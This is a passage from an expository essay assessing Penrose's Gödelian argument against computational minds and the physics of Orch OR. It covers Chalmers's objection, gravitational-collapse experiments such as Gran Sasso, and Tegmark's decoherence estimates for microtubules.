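His other reply is that even if nobody could understand a finished robot mathematician, people would know the procedures that produced it, such as neural network training, and could in principle use them to construct the corresponding formal system. However, someone can know exactly how a system was produced without knowing that everything it will ever assert is true. The 1989 argument therefore does not rule out a sound algorithm that nobody can recognise as sound. Chalmers accepts the more careful conclusion about "knowably sound" algorithms and says it poses no threat to AI.

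### Could mathematicians be certain that they are sound?

Chalmers finds the 1994 argument much more challenging. He thinks it fails at step 2, where Penrose assumes that mathematicians know that their own methods are sound. With help from Daryl McCullough, another contributor to the symposium, he shows that such certainty leads to a contradiction even if the mind is not a computer.

If a reasoner can do arithmetic, draw simple inferences and report its own beliefs, Gödel's method gives it a sentence S that amounts to "I do not believe S". If it believed S, it would know that it did, and so would know that S was false, which would make its beliefs inconsistent. The reasoner can follow this argument, so it knows that if its beliefs are consistent, it does not believe S, and S is therefore true. If it is also certain that its beliefs are consistent, it will conclude that S is true. It then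 believes S, so its beliefs are inconsistent. Chalmers concludes that Penrose should give up the certainty that one's beliefs are consistent, and that he was wrong to blame the contradiction on the assumption that thought is computation.

Penrose answers that his argument requires soundness only for P-sentences. He describes a reasoner that gives verdicts only on P-sentences and always gets them right. This reasoner can privately believe that its verdicts are correct without contradiction. S is not a P-sentence, so the reasoner never has to give a verdict on it.

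This shows that some reasoners could trust themselves completely, but the one Penrose describes is not a computer, as he says. The restriction to P-sentences would not help a computer. As Feferman explains, a formal system that includes Peano arithmetic is sound for P-sentences exactly when it is consistent, and a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency. The 1994 argument therefore leaves two possibilities, that human mathematical thought is not computable or that mathematicians cannot establish with certainty that all their methods together are sound.

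Penrose rejects the second possibility because, he argues, proof exists to produce belief, so anyone who uses a method of proof already trusts it. Lucas argues that we must assume our own consistency to think at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* replies that having to assume something does not make it true. Trusting each method one uses is also much weaker than being certain that every method humans could ever accept is free of error. Lucas himself mentions that naive set theory was deeply rooted in common sense but turned out to be inconsistent.

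### Fallible mathematicians and fallible machines

Both of Penrose's arguments assume that the mathematician's methods are sound. Aaronson says that he cannot directly see which formal systems are consistent. He would bet heavily that Peano arithmetic is consistent and thinks standard set theory seems consistent too, but he has no idea about a version with an extra axiom about an enormous infinite set. He reaches these opinions by trial and error, and Gödel's theorem does not prevent a program from doing the same. Turing had already given much the same answer in his paper on machine intelligence, where he argued that people make mistakes, so there is no reason to insist that a machine be infallible.

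Drew McDermott, another *Psyche* contributor, gave the example of Alfred Kempe, who in 1879 published a proof that four colours are enough for any map. Mathematicians did not find the flaw in it until 1890.

Penrose replies that such mistakes are correctable, and that his argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle, measured against an ideal standard that they can recognise. He adds that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it. Lucas makes the related point that although anything follows from a contradiction in ordinary logic, people who notice that they have contradicted themselves withdraw one of the claims rather than believing everything.

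But a machine can correct its mistakes too. Suppose a program has to output whether some computation ever stops. It outputs "never" immediately, runs the computation, and changes its output if the computation stops. Its final output is right in every case, including cases that a given formal system cannot settle. This is consistent with Gödel's and Turing's theorems because the program has no general way to identify which of its "never" outputs are final. So fallible judgements that improve over time are not evidence of anything non-computable. Penrose's argument needs judgements that are final and that mathematicians know to be final, which he calls "unassailable", but Kempe's readers presumably thought his flawed proof met that standard.

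Penrose allows that it might seem reasonable to regard actual mathematicians as computational even if their ideal is not, but he asks how a computational being could strive for a non-computable ideal. The program that revises its answers is a simple example. Its answers about whether a computation stops converge on the truth, although no algorithm can decide the question in every case.

Chalmers's objection works even if human reasoning is sound, provided that people cannot be certain that it is. He prefers not to rely on human error because he finds it implausible that people must be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true.

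Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion than Penrose. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems of a certain type that are absolutely unsolvable. Feferman quotes this with approval and leaves the choice open. He also corrects several technical errors in *Shadows of the Mind*, which Penrose accepted, though Feferman doesn't think the errors defeat the book's argument by themselves. Feferman considers a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he says Penrose's argument does nothing to strengthen that view.

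### What machine mathematics can show

If thought is non-computable in the way Penrose describes, people must be able to do something that computers cannot. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025) sort objections to conscious AI by the level at which they apply. They place the non-computability objection at the level of inputs and outputs, because anyone who raises it must hold that digital systems lack some problem-solving capacity. The performance of actual computers is therefore relevant to the objection.

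Even so, no proof found by a computer can refute the logical argument. Any proof whose every step a machine can check is a proof in a formal system, so a machine could in principle find it by searching through all possible proofs. Neither Lucas nor Penrose denied this. They claimed that no single machine can match everything mathematicians could establish in principle, and no finite collection of results can disprove that.

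A defender might also say that AI systems get their understanding from the human mathematics in their training data. Penrose made a similar point about a computer that looks up stored answers, since whoever wrote the answers must have understood the problems. But a model cannot look up a proof that nobody has written, and if another program has checked the proof, no person needs to judge each step. The model may still have learned its methods from people, as human students do.

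Computers' achievements can still count against Penrose's practical expectations. He argued that sensitive enough questioning would usually expose a computer that lacked genuine understanding, and he did not believe that a computer-controlled robot could talk as fluently and intelligently as the fictional one in his book. AI chatbots now converse fluently on many subjects, including mathematics, so he appears to have been wrong about that. If mathematical understanding were non-computable and mathematicians relied on it in their daily work, research-level mathematics should be among the first places where computers got stuck. An AI system that regularly proved new theorems at that level on ordinary digital hardware would therefore be evidence against a practical barrier, though it would not affect the logical argument.

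Lucas did not expect such a practical barrier. He thought machines might outdo human minds in nearly every respect, and conceded that the question each one fails is rather trivial. He wanted to show that minds and machines are different, which requires only one such question for each machine. Turing had pointed out that another machine could answer the question that the first one fails. So even if the Lucas–Penrose argument is right, AI systems could do all the mathematics anyone needs from them while each remained unable to prove its own consistency. To justify a practical ceiling on AI, defenders of the argument would have to identify a useful task that every computer must fail for this reason.

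## The proposed gravitational collapse and the experiments that test it

Penrose looks for the non-computable process in quantum measurement, which physicists have never agreed how to interpret. Between measurements, a quantum state changes smoothly according to the Schrödinger equation, which a computer can solve. After a measurement, physicists replace the superposition with the single state that matches the outcome, and call this collapse. The textbook theory gives the probability of each outcome but does not define what counts as a measurement. Penrose proposes that collapse is a real event that happens once a superposition involves enough displaced mass, whether or not anyone measures anything. He calls it objective reduction, the "OR" in Orch OR.

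### From a displaced mass to a collapse time

In general relativity, mass curves the space and time around it. An object in a superposition of two positions would therefore produce a superposition of two slightly different spacetimes. Penrose argues that this superposition is unstable, because the two spacetimes provide no common standard for how the state should change with time. In *The conscious connection*, Hameroff and Powell compare his idea to the many-worlds interpretation, in which every superposition splits the universe into separate branches. In Penrose's version, the split begins but only one branch survives.

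The lifetime of the superposition depends on how much the two arrangements of mass differ. The measure of this difference is the gravitational self-energy, E_G. If the two arrangements are the same object in two places, E_G is the energy needed to pull one copy of the object out of the gravitational field of another copy that starts in the same position. The average time to collapse is then:

τ ≈ ħ / E_G

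Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. Hameroff and Penrose compare τ to the half-life of a radioactive atom, because individual collapses would happen at random times around the average. They estimate that an isolated electron could stay in superposition for thousands of years or more, while a 10-kilogram cat would collapse in less than 10^-43 seconds.

For a collapse after 25 milliseconds, the formula gives:

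E_G ≈ 1.05 × 10^-34 joule-seconds / 0.025 seconds ≈ 4 × 10^-33 joules

The thermal energy of a single molecule at body temperature is about a trillion times E_G. Hameroff and Penrose reply that E_G is an uncertainty that sets the time of collapse and exerts no force, so it does not compete with chemical energies. That answers the objection that gravity is too weak to move a molecule, but the superposition would still have to survive the surrounding thermal motion for 25 milliseconds.

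### How many tubulins a collapse needs

In 1996, Hameroff and Penrose, in *Orchestrated Objective Reduction of Quantum Coherence in Brain Microtubules*, worked out how many tubulins would supply enough gravitational self-energy. They treated a tubulin as a collection of carbon nuclei, each with mass *m* and radius *a* of 2.5 femtometres (a femtometre is 10^-15 metres). Once a nucleus has moved clear of its starting position, its contribution is roughly Gm²/*a*, where G is the gravitational constant. A tubulin has the mass of about 9,000 carbon nuclei, so in ordinary units:

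10^-47 joules per nucleus × 9,000 nuclei ≈ 10^-43 joules per tubulin

4 × 10^-33 joules / 10^-43 joules per tubulin = 4 × 10^10 tubulins

Hameroff and Penrose's own figure for 25 milliseconds is 2 × 10^10. The difference comes from rounding.

The number of tubulins needed for collapse depends heavily on how concentrated the mass is. For an event lasting 500 milliseconds, the 1996 paper gives 10^9 tubulins if the mass is in carbon nuclei, 5 × 10^9 if it is in separate protons and neutrons, and 6 × 10^13 if each half of the tubulin is a uniform sphere. Hameroff and Penrose chose the lowest number because the arrangement with the highest energy would collapse first. But they assumed that each nucleus has a position defined to within its own radius, which is far more precise than in ordinary matter.

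### What the microtubules would add

Objective reduction would happen in any matter, so the theory also has to explain what is special about microtubules. If superposed tubulins become entangled with the water around them, E_G also includes the displaced water, which often contributes most of the total. The collapse then happens early, and its outcome is as random as the water's movements. Hameroff and Penrose therefore require the tubulins to stay isolated until they reach the threshold on their own.

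Hameroff and Penrose propose the following sequence. Signals arriving at a neuron's synapses set the initial states of its tubulins. Proteins attached to the microtubules restrict which patterns of tubulin states can develop, a process they call "orchestration". The tubulins enter a joint superposition and carry out a quantum computation, which can extend to neighbouring neurons through gap junctions, channels that connect the insides of two cells. As more tubulins join, the superposition's gravitational self-energy, E_G, grows and the time to collapse shortens. Eventually the tubulins collapse together into definite states. Hameroff and Penrose identify this event with a moment of conscious experience, and they suppose that the resulting states influence whether the neuron fires and how its synapses change.

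Everything before the collapse is computable, so the non-computable element would have to lie in which outcome the collapse selects. The formula gives only the time of the collapse, and the 1996 paper uses the ordinary quantum probabilities for the outcomes. A non-computable rule for choosing between outcomes is an additional hypothesis, and Hameroff and Penrose have no equation for it.

### From half a second to a ten-millionth of a second

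The 500 milliseconds in the 1996 paper came from experiments by Benjamin Libet and others on the delay between brain activity and awareness. By the paper's estimate, which assumed 10^7 tubulins per neuron, 100 neurons would be enough if all their tubulins took part, or 10,000 if 1% did. The paper also included 25 milliseconds as an alternative, and later versions of the hypothesis adopted that figure to match a brain rhythm of about 40 cycles a second. In the early versions, a tubulin's two states were different shapes, with its mass displaced by about 0.2 nanometres between them.

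By 2014, Hameroff and Penrose had abandoned the shape changes, which require energy and generate heat. They now rely on electric dipoles (small separations of charge) or magnetic dipoles (from the magnetism of electrons), which would shift the nuclei by only a few femtometres. If nuclei have sharp positions, the smaller shift reduces E_G only slightly, because a nucleus contributes most of its E_G once it has moved farther than its own diameter.

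Hameroff and Penrose also suggested a much shorter collapse time. Two oscillations with slightly different frequencies produce beats as they drift in and out of step, at a rate equal to the difference between the frequencies. If microtubules had quantum oscillations at 10.000000 and 10.000040 megahertz, the beats would come 40 times a second. A superposition would then need to last only about 10^-8 to 10^-7 seconds, even though conscious moments would follow the slower rhythm of the beats. This proposal requires Hameroff and Penrose to amend the collapse rule so that a collapse fixes the timing of an ordinary oscillation instead of selecting one of two positions. They describe the amendment as tentative.

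A shorter collapse time makes isolation easier but requires more tubulins. Ma and Wang (2026), in *Quantum theories of consciousness*, write that a collapse after 10^-7 seconds requires 10^15 of the brain's roughly 10^19 tubulins. If a million tubulins took part in each neuron, as in Hameroff and Penrose's estimate for a 25-millisecond collapse, this would involve a billion neurons, compared with 20,000 in their estimate.

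| Version | Time to collapse | E_G in joules | Tubulins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 500 milliseconds | 2 × 10^-34 | 10^9 |
| Matched to the 40-cycle rhythm | 25 milliseconds | 4 × 10^-33 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Megahertz oscillations | 10^-7 seconds | 10^-27 | 10^15 |

Ma and Wang also call collapse times as short as 10^-12 seconds feasible for the theory. But at the same E_G per tubulin, a collapse that fast would need 10^20 tubulins, ten times as many as they say the brain contains.

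### Diósi's version and its side effect

The Hungarian physicist Lajos Diósi proposed the same collapse time before Penrose, starting from limits on how precisely anyone can measure a gravitational field. Physicists therefore call the proposal the Diósi–Penrose model. The name is misleading because only Diósi supplied an equation for how the collapse unfolds.

In the formula, the gravitational self-energy of a point is infinite, so a superposition of point particles would collapse instantly. To avoid this, Diósi and Penrose both spread the mass of each particle over a small width, R₀. A smaller R₀ means more concentrated mass and a faster collapse. Diósi first used the size of an atomic nucleus, but critics pointed out in 1990 that this would have effects that experimenters would already have noticed. For example, a gas would warm by about 10^-4 degrees a second, or nearly 9 degrees a day.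 Diósi then left R₀ as an unknown for experiments to determine. Penrose instead sets it equal to the spread in the position of the nuclei in the material, which leaves no adjustable number.

In Diósi's equation, a random disturbance constantly acts on all matter and gradually collapses superpositions. It also slightly jostles every particle, including those that are not in a superposition of distant positions. Charged particles emit radiation when they accelerate, so ordinary matter should give off very faint X-rays and gamma rays. Experimenters can look for this radiation without putting anything large into a superposition.

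### The search under Gran Sasso

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for the radiation in a laboratory beneath the Gran Sasso mountains in Italy, where the rock reduces cosmic rays by a factor of almost a million. Their detector was a germanium crystal 8 centimetres long and 8 centimetres across, surrounded by copper and lead. The crystal and the materials around it, including 62 kilograms of very pure copper, were also the possible sources of the radiation.

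The analysis covered gamma rays with energies between 1 and 3.8 million electronvolts. Their wavelengths are much shorter than an atom but longer than a nucleus, so all the protons in a nucleus should emit together. That makes the predicted signal proportional to the square of the number of protons, which is 1,024 for germanium because it has 32 protons. The signal is also proportional to 1/R₀³, so halving R₀ would make it eight times as large.

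In about 62 days of data, the detector recorded 576 events in this range. A simulation of the known radioactivity in the apparatus predicted 506, and ordinary radioactivity that the simulation underestimated may account for the other 70. Penrose's rule sets R₀ to the spread of the nuclei, which is about 5 × 10^-12 metres in the cooled germanium. With that value, Donadi and colleagues' formula predicts roughly 140,000 events on top of those from radioactivity. The team concluded with 95% probability that R₀ is greater than 5.4 × 10^-11 metres, about eleven times the value from Penrose's rule.

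*Did the Gran Sasso Experiment Rule Out the Diósi-Penrose Theory?* (Curceanu, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) reports that two other experiments have since strengthened this bound. In 2022 the Majorana Demonstrator, which also used germanium, raised it to about 8.7 × 10^-11 metres, a figure that includes a correction and a conversion between two conventions for defining E_G. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has now raised it to 4.5 × 10^-10 metres at 95% confidence. Because the radiation is inversely proportional to the cube of R₀, this 8.3-fold improvement over Gran Sasso corresponds to radiation more than 500 times weaker.

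### Which version the experiments exclude

Donadi and colleagues wrote in 2021 that their result ruled out Penrose's proposal "in the present formulation". The 2026 paper, which shares three authors with theirs, including Diósi, is more precise. The experiments exclude the combination of Diósi's equation with Penrose's rule for R₀ if the random disturbance is white noise, meaning that it is equally strong at all the relevant frequencies.

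| Version | Status |
|---|---|
| Diósi's equation with white noise, R₀ set by the spread of the nuclei | Excluded |
| Diósi's equation with white noise, R₀ adjustable | Excluded for R₀ below 4.5 × 10^-10 metres |
| Equations with a different kind of disturbance | Not excluded in general |
| Penrose's collapse time without Diósi's equation | Untested |

The surviving equations also have problems. A disturbance that was weaker at high frequencies would produce fewer gamma rays, but its supporters would have to specify it exactly and check it against experiments at lower frequencies. A larger R₀ slows collapse, perhaps too much to explain why everyday objects have definite positions. Donadi and colleagues add that an adjustable R₀ has no physical justification. McQueen (2023), in *Have underground radiation measurements refuted the Orch OR theory?*, is not persuaded, arguing that measuring R₀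 experimentally would connect it to physics well enough.

### What the bound does to Orch OR

In 2022, Maaneli Derakhshani worked with Diósi and three other members of the Gran Sasso team to apply the 2021 result to Orch OR. They concluded that the theory is highly implausible if it relies on the simplest kind of gravitational collapse. Hameroff and Penrose's calculation uses 2.5 femtometres for both the width of each nucleus's mass and the distance the nucleus moves. The Gran Sasso bound requires the width to be at least 20,000 times larger, so the two copies of the nucleus overlap almost completely and E_G becomes tiny.

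When the displacement is much smaller than R₀, E_G is proportional to 1/R₀³. An event after 25 milliseconds would then need 4 × 10^23 tubulins in 4 × 10^17 neurons, according to McQueen's summary of the 2022 paper. That is about four million times as many neurons as the brain has.

A larger displacement would reduce the number of tubulins needed. XENONnT's bound on R₀ is larger than the usual distance between neighbouring atoms in a protein, so at that R₀ a tubulin's mass would be spread almost uniformly. The 1996 calculation, which similarly used uniform spheres, gives about 10^15 tubulins for collapse in 25 milliseconds if the mass moves by 0.2 nanometres. The brain has that many, but this version would rely again on the shape changes that Hameroff and Penrose abandoned.

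### The defence of Penrose's version

McQueen, a philosopher at Chapman University, accepts that the 2022 argument refutes one variant of Orch OR but says nobody ever advocated that variant. Although Hameroff and Penrose call their collapse scheme "Diósi–Penrose", they take only the collapse time from it. Penrose thinks collapse is instantaneous, whereas in Diósi's equation it is gradual. He also thinks collapse acts retroactively, so that afterwards the particle has always been near the selected position. On this view, the particle never jumps there, so it doesn't accelerate suddenly and emits no radiation.

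Donadi and colleagues derived Diósi's equation from the collapse time and one further assumption, that collapses happen at random like radioactive decays. Hameroff and Penrose also compare collapse to radioactive decay, so they need to explain why the radiation doesn't follow. Retroactive collapse would provide an explanation, but Penrose has not worked it out mathematically. McQueen thinks it is reasonable to wait for better concepts, since the collapse theories that do have exact equations have run into difficulties with radiation and relativity. That is a fair reason to continue the research, but nobody can check whether retroactive collapse avoids the radiation until someone writes down the equations.

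Penrose's version also has a problem that doesn't depend on radiation. His rule sets R₀ equal to the actual spread of the nuclei, and in 2014 he and Hameroff acknowledged that this spread is considerable in most materials. In the cooled germanium it was 2,000 times the 2.5 femtometres they had used for tubulin. If the nuclei in tubulin are spread equally widely and move by only 2.5 femtometres, the same cube rule gives about 3 × 10^20 tubulins for a 25-millisecond event. That is three times as many as the brain contains, even on Hameroff and Penrose's higher count of 10^9 per neuron. A collapse time of 10^-7 seconds would require far more.

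### A direct test

To test the collapse time directly, experimenters would have to put a fairly heavy object into a superposition of two positions, isolate it from its surroundings and measure how long the superposition lasts. They can detect a superposition through interference, the pattern that appears when the two possibilities combine. If gravity causes collapse, the interference should disappear after about τ, and τ should vary with the object's mass and displacement as Penrose's formula predicts. If the interference lasted much longer, the formula would be wrong.

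In 2003, Penrose and three colleagues proposed an experiment that would put a tiny mirror, with a mass of about 10^-12 kilograms, in a superposition of two positions. Donadi and colleagues calculate that this superposition should collapse after 2 to 13 milliseconds. Hameroff and Penrose describe another possibility, a crystal cube 10 micrometres wide in a superposition of two positions separated by about the diameter of an atomic nucleus. That superposition would take seconds or perhaps minutes to collapse.

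No existing experiment combines a large mass, a large separation and a long duration. Physicists have separated the two positions of rubidium atoms by half a metre, but each atom has a mass of only 1.4 × 10^-25 kilograms. They have also observed interference with molecules of more than 25,000 atomic mass units, which are still tens of billions of times lighter than the mirror. An experiment with vibrations in diamond involved about 10^16 carbon atoms, but the vibrations lasted only about 10^-12 seconds. In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose thought a test was close to the limit of the technology available then. Curceanu and colleagues still consider it out of reach in 2026, mainly because heat and other disturbances destroy the interference first.

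### What a confirmed collapse would leave open

If the mirror did collapse in the predicted time, physicists would have discovered a fundamental law that applies to all matter, including rocks and livers. Most collapses would be the random kind that Hameroff and Penrose do not count as conscious. Orch OR would still need evidence that tubulins in living neurons form a joint superposition, that enough of them stay isolated until they collapse, and that the outcome affects when neurons fire. *Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness*, a 2026 review, notes that nobody has demonstrated quantum processing by microtubules in a living brain. Ma and Wang, who see promise in some of the laboratory work on microtubules, say it is highly uncertain whether neurons could meet Penrose's condition for collapse.

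The tests Hameroff has proposed wouldn't settle this either. He suggests looking for quantum optical effects in microtubules and checking whether anaesthetics weaken them, but those effects and gravitational collapse could each exist without the other. McQueen also points out that if experiments refuted the gravitational formula, supporters could base Orch OR on a different theory of collapse.

Collapse is also not computation, and in Diósi's equation its outcomes are random. Showing that real outcomes were non-computable would be much harder than measuring τ, because for any finite list of results, there is a program that can reproduce it. Experimenters would need a theory that specified the non-computable rule, and evidence for it.

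The collapse formula doesn't support the figure of 10^27 operations per second either. If each tubulin ends in one of two states, a collapse produces at most one bit per tubulin. Forty collapses a second, each involving 2 × 10^10 tubulins, would therefore produce at most 8 × 10^11 bits a second. The megahertz version, with 10^15 tubulins and ten million collapses a second, could produce up to 10^22 bits a second. These limits apply only to the results of the collapses. The amount of quantum computation before each collapse can't be calculated from E_G, which measures only how much mass the tubulins displace.

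## Calculations of how long quantum states last in microtubules

Orch OR needs a superposition of tubulins to last about 25 milliseconds, which Hameroff and Penrose chose to match a brain rhythm. Decoherence could destroy it much sooner. Water molecules and ions (charged atoms) move constantly inside a neuron, and any particle that responds differently to the superposed alternatives carries away a record of them. The alternatives can then no longer interfere with each other, so a quantum computation that depends on this interference fails. Physicists' estimates of how long decoherence takes in a microtubule range from 10^-13 seconds to a tenth of a second, mainly because they assume different distances between the alternatives.

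### How a decoherence time is calculated

An object can move almost without friction and still lose its quantum behaviour almost immediately. Tegmark (1999) illustrates this in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes* with a tiny grain floating in water. If the grain were in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart, the first water molecule to hit it would destroy the superposition. That collision would barely slow the grain, which is so much heavier than a molecule that friction needs a great many collisions to stop it. Tegmark suspects that some claims about long-lived quantum states in the brain overlook the difference between slowing an object and destroying its superposition.

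A superposition of two positions survives a collision only if the positions are closer together than the wavelength of the particle that hits it. That wavelength is about 0.03 nanometres for a sodium ion or a water molecule at body temperature. If a million ions share the superposition, a collision with any one of them can destroy it, so it lasts a millionth as long as it would with one ion.

Ions can also destroy a superposition without touching it. A charge in two places at once pushes a nearby ion slightly differently from each place, and the ion's motion soon shows which push it received. Tegmark's formula for the time this takes is:

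τ ≈ a³ √(mkT) / (N g q² s)

Here *a* is the distance to the ion, *m* is the ion's mass and kT is the thermal energy. *N* is the number of elementary charges in superposition, *q* is the size of one charge, *g* is the constant in Coulomb's law, and *s* is the distance between the alternatives. The superposition lasts longer if the ion is farther away, and for less time if more charge is involved or the alternatives are farther apart.

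### Tegmark's result

Tegmark first considered a neuron in a superposition of firing and not firing. About a million sodium ions would then each be in two places at once, on opposite sides of the cell membrane and about 10 nanometres apart. He calculated that collisions would end this superposition in about 10^-20 seconds. Even a superposition of a single ion would last only about 10^-14 seconds. Orch OR's defenders accept that neurons are unlikely to enter such superpositions, and their theory doesn't need them to.

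Tegmark modelled a kink in a microtubule, which is a boundary between tubulins whose electric dipoles point one way along the tube and those whose dipoles point the other way. In some models, kinks travel along microtubules and carry energy or information. Tegmark put the charge around a kink at about 940 electron charges, based on 18 calcium ions on each of the tube's 13 columns. He took the distance to the nearest outside ion as 26 nanometres and the separation between the kink's two positions as 24 nanometres, the width of the tube. These inputs give about 4 × 10^-14 seconds, which he rounded to 10^-13. Orch OR's 25 milliseconds is 250 billion times longer than the rounded figure.

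He left out collisions with water near the microtubule, because some theorists argue that this water is ordered and belongs to the quantum state. He also ignored about a thousand ions only slightly farther away than the nearest one. Including either would have shortened his estimate. A kink takes about 5 × 10^-7 seconds to cross a short microtubule, so by this estimate it would lose its superposition long before it reached the other end.

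### The reply from Orch OR's defenders

In 2002, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski objected that Tegmark had tested a theory nobody held. The objection is fair, because the kink came from a classical model of energy transport, whereas in Orch OR at that time, each tubulin was in a superposition of two shapes. The three researchers adapted Tegmark's formula to a tubulin and got 10^-5 to 10^-4 seconds, eight or nine orders of magnitude longer than his result.

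The largest change was to the separation between a tubulin's two positions. They argued that it could be a few femtometres, millions of times less than the 24-nanometre width of a microtubule, because the gravitational calculation only requires each atomic nucleus to move by about its own diameter. They also replaced the kink's charge with the electric dipole of a tubulin, whose positive and negative charges largely cancel at a distance. Finally, they included a factor of 10 to account for water and protein weakening electric forces, and corrected the distance to the nearest ion, since Tegmark had used the tube's diameter instead of the radius in his formula.

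If the separation is 5 femtometres, roughly the diameter of a carbon nucleus, the changes have these effects:

| Input | Tegmark | Reply | Effect on the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation | 24 nanometres | 5 femtometres | 5 million times longer |
| Charge | 940 electron charges | Dipole of one tubulin | About 600 times longer |
| Weakening of electric forces | None | Factor of 10 | 10 times longer |
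| Distance to nearest ion | 26 nanometres | 14 nanometres | About 6 times shorter |

Together, they turn 4 × 10^-14 seconds into about 2 × 10^-4 seconds, close to the top of the range in the reply.

The reply's choice of separation is hard to justify for the version of Orch OR it defended. Moving a nucleus by its own diameter may be enough for the gravitational calculation, but decoherence depends on how far the charges move. In that version, a tubulin's mass was supposed to move about 0.2 nanometres when the protein changed shape, which is 40,000 times the diameter of the nucleus. With that distance, the reply's formula gives a decoherence time of about 5 × 10^-9 seconds. The much smaller shifts of nuclei in the 2014 version fit the calculation better, but those shifts come from electrons rearranging, and nearby ions respond to the electrons as well as to the nuclei.

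The revised time is also for a single tubulin, while a collapse after 25 milliseconds needs about 2 × 10^10 tubulins in a joint superposition. If they are all in one state in the first alternative and all in the other state in the second, and each has its own nearest ion, Tegmark's approximation divides the time by the square root of the number of tubulins. This reduces it from 10^-4 seconds to less than 10^-9. The megahertz version of Orch OR needs only 10^-8 to 10^-7 seconds, but it involves 10^15 tubulins, which reduces the time to a few trillionths of a second by the same rule. Some joint states are less fragile than this one, so a defender of Orch OR could try to find one that lasts longer and still displaces enough mass.

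### Objections to the formula

Tegmark's formula predicts that superpositions don't last as long at lower temperatures. Real quantum devices usually behave the opposite way, and Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski see this as evidence that the theory behind the formula is wrong. The prediction comes from Tegmark's assumption that the nearby ion's position has the smallest spread quantum mechanics allows at a given temperature. This minimum grows as the temperature falls, and a more spread-out ion destroys the superposition faster. The objection is a good reason not to apply the formula near absolute zero. At body temperature, though, the assumption lengthens his estimate, so dropping it would not help Orch OR.

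The formula also assumes that decoherence ends before the microtubule or its surroundings have time to change. As the reply points out, that is reasonable for 10^-13 seconds but not for 10^-4. An ion in water can drift hundreds of nanometres in 10^-4 seconds, and many others would pass the microtubule in that time. However, the reply's figure comes from a formula with the same assumption, so it is unreliable for the same reason.

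*Non-Equilibrium Quantum Brain Dynamics*, a 2024 paper that defends quantum models, objects that Tegmark ignored the brain's continuous supply of energy. It also calls his division by a million ions "a strange procedure". That division is part of his calculation for a firing neuron, and it does not change the conclusion, since a single ion gives 10^-14 seconds. The objection about energy is more serious, because lasers stay coherent at room temperature by drawing on a power source that replaces what they lose, and the 2002 reply suggests that cells might do something similar. But a laser keeps many photons in step in one robust state, whereas a quantum computer has to preserve whatever superposition the computation has reached, which a supply of energy does not do by itself.

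In *Quantum Models of Mind*, Rosa and Faber disagree with parts of both calculations. They conclude that Orch OR is incompatible with decoherence, but they don't think Tegmark's examples rule out every quantum model of the brain. They propose a quantum model in which decoherence takes the role that Orch OR gives to gravity.

### Shielding by gel and ordered water

Even 10^-4 seconds is 250 times too short for a 25-millisecond event. To close the gap, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski assume that the protein actin forms a gel around bundles of microtubules. Water molecules line up along the surfaces of the actin and the microtubules, and they suggest that this ordered water keeps disturbances away. The nearest disturbing ion would then be on the order of a hundred nanometres away. In their version of the formula, the time increases with the fourth power of this distance, which brings their estimate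 to 10^-2 to 10^-1 seconds.

There is evidence that water forms ordered layers next to protein surfaces and that actin gels form and dissolve in neurons. To shield a microtubule, though, the gel would also have to exclude the ions in the surrounding fluid or stop them from responding to the tubulins. Tegmark puts the spacing between these ions at about 2 nanometres, so a cube of fluid 100 nanometres across would normally contain over 100,000 of them. Ions that gather around a charged protein do weaken its electric field farther out, but Tegmark notes that the closest ions, which do this screening, also cause most of the decoherence.

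The gel also has to let information in and out. The defenders suggest that it sets while the microtubules compute, then turns liquid so that the microtubules can interact with the rest of the cell. If conscious events happen 40 times a second, each cycle would have to finish within 25 milliseconds. The defenders cite evidence that gel cycles can be rapid and accompany the release of chemical messengers at synapses, but no evidence that the cycles isolate a quantum state.

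### Tubulin switches and Fröhlich condensation

In the early versions of Orch OR, a tubulin's two shapes served as the states of a qubit. Fröhlich condensation, the source of the shared vibration that Hameroff uses as a clock, was supposed to keep many tubulins coherent. According to *Hamiltonian Dynamics and Fundamental Phenomena in Biophysics*, a 2026 review, energy supplied to a molecule moves between its vibrations and is more likely to move to a lower frequency than to a higher one. Once the supply passes a threshold, the surplus collects in the vibration with the lowest frequency. Fröhlich condensation requires continuous power, so it can't happen in a molecule at equilibrium with its surroundings.

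The chemist Jeffrey Reimers and four colleagues, including Laura McKemmish, tested both ideas in 2009. They found that the change of shape was an irreversible chemical reaction, as summarised in *The Revised Penrose-Hameroff Orchestrated Objective-Reduction Proposal for Human Consciousness* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2013). A qubit needs two states that it can move between without leaving a trace in its surroundings, such as the states of a vibration, and an irreversible reaction does not provide them.

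Their other study, *Weak, strong, and coherent regimes of Fröhlich condensation* (Reimers, McKemmish and colleagues, 2009), found that the condensate would be extremely incoherent, even though one vibration would hold a large share of the energy. Any significant effect would also require the system to be very far from equilibrium, with some parts hotter than 500 kelvin (about 227 °C) in room-temperature surroundings, which a protein in a living cell could not tolerate.

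A later experiment did find possible signs of Fröhlich condensation. *Terahertz radiation induces non-thermal structural changes associated with Fröhlich condensation* (2015) reports that radiation changed the structure of a protein crystal in a way that heating did not seem to explain. The protein was not tubulin, and the radiation came from a laboratory source. *Probing the existence of non-thermal Terahertz radiation induced changes* calls such effects controversial for proteins in water, partly because water absorbs the radiation strongly and heats up. Physicists have also derived Fröhlich condensation from classical equations, so finding it in a microtubule would not prove that tubulins were in superposition.

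In 2014, Hameroff and Penrose suggested several possible qubits to replace the shape changes, including electric dipoles associated with London forces, magnetic dipoles, and the spins of atomic nuclei. London forces arise when a brief fluctuation of the electrons in one molecule creates a dipole, which then induces another in a neighbouring molecule. Reimers and colleagues object that a qubit needs two definite states, and a fluctuation is not a state. They also say Hameroff and Penrose don't explain how the magnetic states would avoid disturbance from moving nuclei, or which nuclei would provide the spins. Quantum processes that involve moving electrons usually lose coherence within 10^-14 to 3 × 10^-11 seconds, so even a weak link to such motion could ruin a qubit.

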